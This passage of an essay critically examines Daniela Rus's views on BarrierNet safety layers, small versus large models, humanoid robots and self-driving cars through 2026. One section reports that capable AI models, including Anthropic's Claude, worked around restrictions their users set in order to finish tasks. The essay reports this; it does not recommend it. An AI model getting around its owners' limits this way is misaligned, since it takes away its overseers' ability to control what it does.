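The proof holds only if the equations for how the machine moves are known and someone has defined the safe region. Xiao and colleagues also list two limitations. The number of safety rules has to be set during training, which is awkward on a street where the number of pedestrians keeps changing. The layer also works in steps, so a machine may leave the safe region between one calculation and the next. If the robot above recalculated its speed only every three seconds, it would travel at 2 m/s for 6 metres and hit the wall. Real controllers are much faster, but the effect still matters near the boundary. In the traffic simulation, cars had to stay 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, and when the training examples ran right along that limit, BarrierNet could let the gap fall slightly below it.

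Measurement error is a bigger problem. If the robot's sensor always reads one metre too far, the robot will measure 2 metres to the wall when it is 1 metre away. If the sensor reads more than 2 metres too far, the robot will hit the wall while still following the rule. The larger obstacle in the simulation was an easier case because the safety formula includes the obstacle's radius, so the layer had the correct size.

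The researchers later studied this problem. *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports tests of BarrierNet on a full-sized car that estimated its own state from camera images. The car followed lanes and avoided parked cars and virtual obstacles added through augmented reality. These tests were much more realistic than a simulation with perfect information, but the mathematical guarantee still depends on how accurate the estimates are.

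BarrierNet corrects actions, but the 8 per cent of errors that Rus used to introduce it are errors of perception, so it does not solve that problem. If the vision system misses a pedestrian, the formula has no distance to use and the layer does not slow the car for them. BarrierNet is most useful when the system has located the obstacle but the network outputs a dangerous action.

BarrierNet does not stop the supervillains either. It keeps a machine within whatever limits its owner sets, and a criminal who owns a drone can set limits that allow the crime.

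The work has attracted companies that need to convince customers to trust autonomous machines. In an episode of Capgemini's *New era of engineering* podcast, Rus and Andy Vickers, AI chief technology officer at Capgemini Engineering, discussed the firm's collaboration with MIT on trusted AI. Capgemini Engineering also helped fund *ABNet* (2024), a follow-up to BarrierNet.

### Capable systems that work around restrictions

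The most serious objection to Rus's account is that she discusses machines that make mistakes and people who misuse machines, but says little about capable systems that get around the limits people set for them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported such behaviour in its own Claude models. The report is not evidence of a catastrophe, but nobody was using the models maliciously, and their competence was part of the problem, because a weaker system would more often have been stopped by the restriction.

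Rus and Mone describe three possible futures in *Why Robots Are an Asset–Not a Threat–to Human Happiness*. In the first, developers keep building larger models that nobody really understands, and this may work out well. In the second, the same approach goes badly, and society comes to depend on a vast system it can neither understand nor repair. Rus calls this her "nightmare" and contrasts it with the Hollywood idea of machines that suddenly become sentient and decide to wipe people out. In the third, which Rus wants, machines are certified and explainable, and people understand their capabilities well.

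Her nightmare is serious, and it overlaps with the objection, because people who can't follow a model's reasoning can't be sure in advance when it will ignore a restriction. But the contrast with Hollywood leaves out the cases in between. A system can treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task without being sentient or wanting to harm anyone.

BarrierNet would be hard to extend to these cases. An AI agent that browses the web has no position, speed or well-understood equations of motion, as a robot approaching a wall does, and nobody can write a formula for how close the agent is to doing something its owner would object to. Rus might answer that this is a good reason to build small, specialised systems, since a 19-neuron steering network will not break into a website. That is a fair defence of her robots, but it applies less well to the large general-purpose models that *The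 Mind's Mirror* recommends to its readers and that companies are now using as agents.

By July 2025 Rus had added "loss of human agency" to her list of long-term risks, alongside AI's effects on the climate. She did not say how people might lose it. The phrase could refer to machines escaping human control, but it could equally refer to people relying on machines and no longer paying attention, like taxi drivers who have stopped looking at the road.

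### Her reply to the charge of utopianism

In 2024, an interviewer for *Communications of the ACM* raised a broader criticism. The interviewer said that optimism about technology was unpopular and asked how Rus would respond to people who called her visions "somewhat utopian". Rus said she understood the scepticism, but that she aimed "to set ambitious goals that drive innovation and positive change" rather than to present a utopian ideal. She believed in staying hopeful while remaining grounded in the practical realities and responsibilities of new technology.

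This is a good defence of ambitious goals, which can be worth having even if nobody reaches them. But Rus also makes predictions, which need evidence. She and Mone write that by combining the heart and the chip, and guiding these tools wisely, "we will solve the largest problems facing our people and our planet". Robots that help surgeons place screws more precisely are evidence that the tools can be useful, but not that governments and companies will guide them wisely. In her interviews that year, Rus proposed few ways to make them do so.

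## Interviews of 2025 and 2026: small models, large models and humanoid robots

In her January 2025 WIRED essay *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence*, Rus returned to the idea she had presented at TED and predicted that 2025 would be the year "when AI will finally make the leap" into the physical world. After text-to-image in 2023 and text-to-video in 2024, she wrote, 2025 would "mark the era of physical intelligence". People would tell robots, power grids and smart homes what they wanted, and the machines would do it.

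Some of her examples were promising. The startup Covariant had raised more than $222 million to deploy warehouse robots that take chatbot-style prompts, and a robot at Carnegie Mellon University had learned parkour with a single camera. She was less careful about her own lab, writing that its system could design and 3D-print a small robot from a prompt in less than a minute, though on stage she had said a few hours. That May she told the Wall Street Journal that designing effective robots was still a very slow process (Bousquette, 2025, *Forget Humanoids. At MIT, Worms and Turtles Are Inspiring a New Generation*).

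The forecast proved largely right for factories. At a Davos panel in January 2026, Shao Tianlan, who runs the Chinese company Mech-Mind Robotics, said the company had delivered more than 10,000 intelligent robots in 12 months, more than in its first eight years combined. Most of the work he described was in factories and logistics centres, where robots had no direct contact with the public, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Living Autonomously* (2026). There was much less evidence of progress elsewhere. That September, Newman (2026) wrote in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that "there is no robot equivalent to ChatGPT".

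Rus's own remarks are the best evidence against the forecast. In the summer of 2026, she said on the NOVA podcast Particles of Thought, in PBS's *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, that AI and robotics were still "two largely different fields". AI worked mainly inside computers and robots were "mostly not intelligent", she said, although this was beginning to change. She had described the situation in almost exactly the same way in 2024, before the year in which the leap was forecast to happen.

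### Why the model should run on the machine

In these interviews Rus repeatedly used the example of a car travelling at 60 miles an hour that has to wait for instructions from a distant data centre. On the NOVA podcast she imagined a delay of 5 or 10 seconds; in 5 seconds the car would travel about 134 metres. Such a delay is more typical of a chatbot composing a long answer than of a network connection, but even in a tenth of a second the car would travel 2.7 metres, and connections sometimes fail.

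Rus also favoured on-device AI, which runs on the phone, car or robot itself, because it keeps data private, costs less to run, and needs less electricity and cooling water. She told Automated in May 2026 that large models resembled the mainframe computers of the past, which only rich organisations could use, and that small models could do for AI what the personal computer did for computing. She believes in a "hybrid future", in which cloud data centres still handle some problems and devices handle others.

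The analogy is imperfect because a small model can also hold less information. Rus accepts this but argues that most tasks don't need all the world's information. That is clearly right for steering a car, but less clear for a household robot that has to deal with whatever a family asks of it.

The 60-mile-an-hour argument is a convincing case for running the model on the car's own computer, but it doesn't show that the model should be a liquid network. A small transformer running there would meet the deadline just as well, so choosing between them requires other evidence. Rus told PBS that liquid models were 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than traditional ones, but she did not say which models she was comparing or on what task.

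Her company's deal with Mercedes-Benz also differs from the example. For now, the company's models will let drivers talk to the car, open the windows, change the temperature or ask for a route. She said self-driving was "potentially in the future" for the partnership. A two-second delay in opening a window isn't dangerous, so privacy, cost and working without a signal are better arguments for this product than speed.

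A car that runs its model locally can still be hacked. Rus pointed out that an attacker could use Wi-Fi to swap a car's controls, so that a driver who tries to brake turns right instead, and that researchers have already demonstrated such attacks. Her group began its self-driving project in 2015 with a meeting called "Autonomous Cars: What Can Go Wrong?" and invited philosophers, ethicists and science fiction writers as well as engineers.

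### What video leaves out

Rus's second argument for a different kind of AI is about data. Companies would like to train robots on video because there is so much of it. Rus had objected at TED that video doesn't capture the forces in a task. She now illustrated this with a carry-on suitcase, which takes much more force to drag up a hill than across a smooth floor. In McKinsey's *The turning point for real-world robotics*, she similarly explained that there are many clips of dancing robots because a dancer hardly touches anything, which makes the training data easy to get.

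Rus's rule is to use equations wherever they can describe the task. A robot can move a cup from one place to another without learning, but it needs learning to wash dishes because nobody can write down all the movements. For such tasks, her lab uses the sensor recordings of people at work that she described at TED. Joseph DelPreto, one of her students, said in CBS News' *MIT scientists show how they're developing AI for humanoid robots* that the recordings show how tense someone's grip is and how stiff their arms are.

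The method works, but developing a task this way is slow. In the lab's model kitchen, an $80,000 humanoid on wheels scooped lemonade powder into a pitcher, stirred it and poured a glass without a mistake, according to Stirm Group's *MIT Living Lab shows humanoid robots still struggle with basic tasks*. The demonstration had been in development for about a year, and the researchers had told the robot where everything was on the table. If each new drink took a year, the approach would never produce a general household helper. Rus told the Davos audience that most robots learn a task in one context and need retraining in the next, and that she wants them to learn skills they can use anywhere.

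She also told Automated that nobody knew which method would work best and that there was not yet a "clear path forward". Some tasks may need only video. For the rest, researchers could collect more physical data, build physics into their models, or have a transformer propose an action and test it in a simulator before the robot carries it out.

She was less cautious when she talked about her own models. At Davos she recommended Liquid AI's models to an audience member who worked with drones, and said that their mathematics "captures the physical world through differential equations". This is easy to misunderstand, because the equation in a liquid network describes an artificial neuron and has no terms for gravity, friction or weight. Equations that describe change over time may well suit the control of moving machines, but the network still has to learn from data that a suitcase is harder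 to pull uphill.

### Humanoids from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, when Tesla was promoting its planned humanoid, Koetsier asked Rus in *Tesla Bot* whether general-purpose robots were the next step. "The more you generalize, the less you optimize", she replied. A general-purpose machine does each task worse than a machine built for it. She preferred to turn ordinary objects such as chairs, doors and shirts into robots, and said humanoids with human abilities were "really quite far away".

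By 2024 she had more to say in favour of humanoid robots. She told Communications of the ACM that a human shape would let robots use buildings and tools designed for people, and that ageing populations and labour shortages were increasing demand for them. But she still thought simpler, task-specific machines might be better for factories, and she expected a laundry-folding robot before a "robotic humanoid Iron Chef".

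In 2025 Rus told the Wall Street Journal that robots had to go beyond the human form to fulfil their promise. Her students were testing a soft robotic turtle for monitoring coral reefs and small underwater spheres that cost less than $200 each. At Davos in January 2026 she said that a general humanoid for the home was "a long way away". A research lab could already supply a robot that folded laundry and loaded the dishwasher, she said, but it might cost half a million dollars.

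In May 2026, Brian Heater, the host of Automated, reminded Rus that she had called humanoids overhyped the year before and asked whether her view had softened. She called them "extraordinarily exciting" and said her lab now had several, but added that "we are not ready for prime time with humanoids just yet". That summer she told PBS that, for the first time in decades, researchers had humanoids they could afford and control.

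Her tone became warmer but her forecast hardly changed, although her main reason for it did. In 2022 she objected to generality itself, an objection that would hold however good the software became. In 2026 she mostly talked about control, physics and common sense, which are problems that engineers may solve.

The older objection is the weaker of the two. Rus likes to compare the robots of the future to smartphones, which are worse than a good camera at taking pictures and worse than a laptop at computing. People buy smartphones anyway because they do many things well enough and manufacturers make them in enormous numbers. A humanoid could succeed in the same way if it were cheap and reliable. Humanoids were neither as of 2026, so her newer argument matters more.

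She also argued that robots lack good hands. Robots are mostly hard plastic and metal, with nothing like the skin on a fingertip. To illustrate this at Davos, she invited the audience to try using their phones with only their fingernails. Shao disagreed about how much this mattered. He had spent several hours using only three fingers and found that "life is just fine", apart from chopsticks. His experiment doesn't answer her point, because his three fingers still had skin. His stronger argument is that plenty of factory work doesn't need human-level dexterity, and Rus largely agrees with that.

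### The robot with the watering can

Rus told the same story to Automated, NOVA and McKinsey. At a conference, a humanoid robot stood in a small mock home with a shelf, a plant and a watering can. She asked what it could do, and it replied that it helped people in the home. She asked it to water the plant, which it did slowly. Then she asked, "Now, can you water my friend here?" The robot picked up the can and was ready to pour water on her friend's expensive Italian shoes.

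Rus tells this story to explain why robots need common sense, and it is a good example. The robot followed the instruction without understanding why people water plants or why a person wouldn't want to be watered. Wet shoes are a minor harm, but a robot that followed a careless instruction involving boiling water could seriously hurt someone while doing exactly what its owner asked. BarrierNet, her lab's safety layer, could have helped only if someone had already defined the friend as off limits for water.

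The story gives less support to her case for small models with a better understanding of physics. That understanding would have helped the robot pour more accurately, but the robot lacked ordinary knowledge about people, and large language models learn a great deal of that from text.

Researchers at CSAIL, Rus's laboratory, are already using them this way. *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* (Shipps, 2026) describes a system in which one language model clarifies a vague request and another picks out the details that matter for the robot's movements. *AI-assisted learning platform helps robots reason beyond literal commands* (Chu, 2026) describes FLEX, another MIT system, which follows explicit instructions while drawing more general lessons from them. A home robot may therefore need a large model to understand the request and a small, fast one to move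 its arms. This would still fit Rus's hybrid future, but the cloud would do more of the computing than her car example suggests.

Rus told CBS News that every robot her lab has built has a red stop button. The button is a sensible precaution, but it only helps if someone is close enough to press it.

### Humanoids and self-driving cars in late 2026

Reporting and commentary from 2026 support Rus's caution about humanoids. In October, MIT Technology Review reported that the most advanced systems could do complex tasks covered by their training data but were very likely to fail at anything outside it, according to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had claimed in January that humanoids would match human ability that year. Prof G Media's summer commentary *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* found none doing meaningful work in Tesla's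 factories, where Elon Musk had promised them by 2025.

The industry is growing all the same. Shah (2026) reports in *They're coming for our bodies* that Tesla has converted car assembly lines in Fremont, California, to build its Optimus humanoid, and that Musk hopes to make a million a year. Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, went public in November. In *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, Black (2026) reported that Agility's latest machines charge faster and work for longer, but that their high cost is still an obstacle. Black also warned that a person with a remote control is usually operating the robots in videos of backflips.

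Robots ran a half marathon in China faster than people. Rus called it an extraordinary feat but a fairly simple problem for the robot's brain, because the course was smooth and free of obstacles and the machine mostly repeated one movement. She often says that getting a robot to do something once for a video is much easier than getting it to do the same thing every day.

Suppose a kitchen task has ten steps, and a robot gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A film crew that allows three attempts has a 94 per cent chance of recording at least one perfect take, but a family that uses the robot to make dinner every evening will see it fail about two nights in five. To complete the task 99 per cent of the time, the robot would have to get each step right about 99.9 per cent of the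 time.

There is one sign that robots may be getting better at unfamiliar tasks. The startup Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.7 model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task outside its training. Rus has been asking for robots that combine old skills in new ways like this. The lemonade robot in her lab already has wheels, and Rodney Brooks, the co-founder of iRobot, expects the successful machines of the 2040s to have wheels and several arms and still be called "humanoid", according to Fortune (2026).

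Self-driving cars are further along than humanoids, but still limited to suitable places. Rus told Automated that Waymo, Google's sister company, offered no rides in Boston because sensors work badly in snow and rain and Boston's drivers are too chaotic. Her lab has a radar that recognises the ground beneath the road, which could help cars drive in snow, but no commercial car uses it yet. Self-driving cars work best at low speeds in closed, carefully mapped areas. Venti Technologies, which she calls "our company", has run driverless trucks around the clock in the Port of Singapore for more than a year.

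On the NOVA podcast she called such trucks "completely safe" away from public roads. That is far too strong a claim for heavy vehicles that share a port with human drivers, especially since she has an interest in the company. At Davos she had said that people still take over in bad weather.

She also criticized Musk's predictions there. She recalled him saying in 2017 that people would be falling asleep at the wheel by 2019, and said he "sometimes gets the timing wrong". She was right, but her own forecast for self-driving cars that year had also been too optimistic.

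### The ceiling on statistical methods

Rus has been much less successful at predicting the limits of AI on a screen. In 2024 she told Communications of the ACM that current advances came from decades-old ideas plus enormous amounts of data and computing power. She said, "I believe these statistical methods have a ceiling", and that without new ideas the results would become "increasingly incremental". In 2026 she said on the NOVA podcast that the latest data showed "diminishing returns" and looked like an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens.

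Yet in May 2026 she had told Automated that agentic AI, which carries out whole projects instead of answering single questions, was "unbelievable", and that its ability to write code was extraordinary. Both statements could be true, since a technology can be astonishing and still be close to its limit, but the evidence from the following autumn is hard to reconcile with a nearby limit.

When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. The evaluator METR reported the same month that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. AI progress may follow an S-curve and eventually flatten,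 but it was still rapid in late 2026.

The results in mathematics count against the word "incremental". In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the study of which calculations are hard even to approximate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. Such a construction also counts against the part of Rus's 2018 claim about creativity.

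These systems can count as a test of the old methods, though Rus could reply that they contain new ideas. On the NOVA podcast, she listed neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, among the methods that people invented decades ago. The one critical addition she named was the transformer, which was already in wide use when she made the claim in 2024. If every later improvement counts as a new idea, no result could show that she was wrong.

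A model can prove a great theorem and still use a lot of electricity, so such results don't answer her complaint about energy. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, for which the credit is disputed, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to Live Science, or about a hundred years of work for one agent. It was a success for the large models she compares to mainframes, but it doesn't justify using a model of that size to adjust a car's heating.

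Her doubts about physical tasks also still hold. A mathematical AI can try thousands of arguments, discard the bad ones and have a computer check the one that remains. A robot holding a full glass gets one attempt, in real time, with poor information from its fingers. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that AI will succeed at physical tasks. Rus's 2024 claim would have been much stronger if she had said only that statistical methods would struggle with the physical world, without also claiming a limit on what they could do elsewhere.

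The mistake also affects her advice about work. The NOVA host, whose son was about to finish a computer science degree, asked her about the future of jobs. She said that people were unlikely to lose their jobs to an AI but might lose them to someone who knew how to use one, so they should learn the tools. This is good advice while the tools need a skilled operator. But in the same interview she described agentic AI as delivering "entire projects", and employers need fewer operators as AI does more of a project alone.
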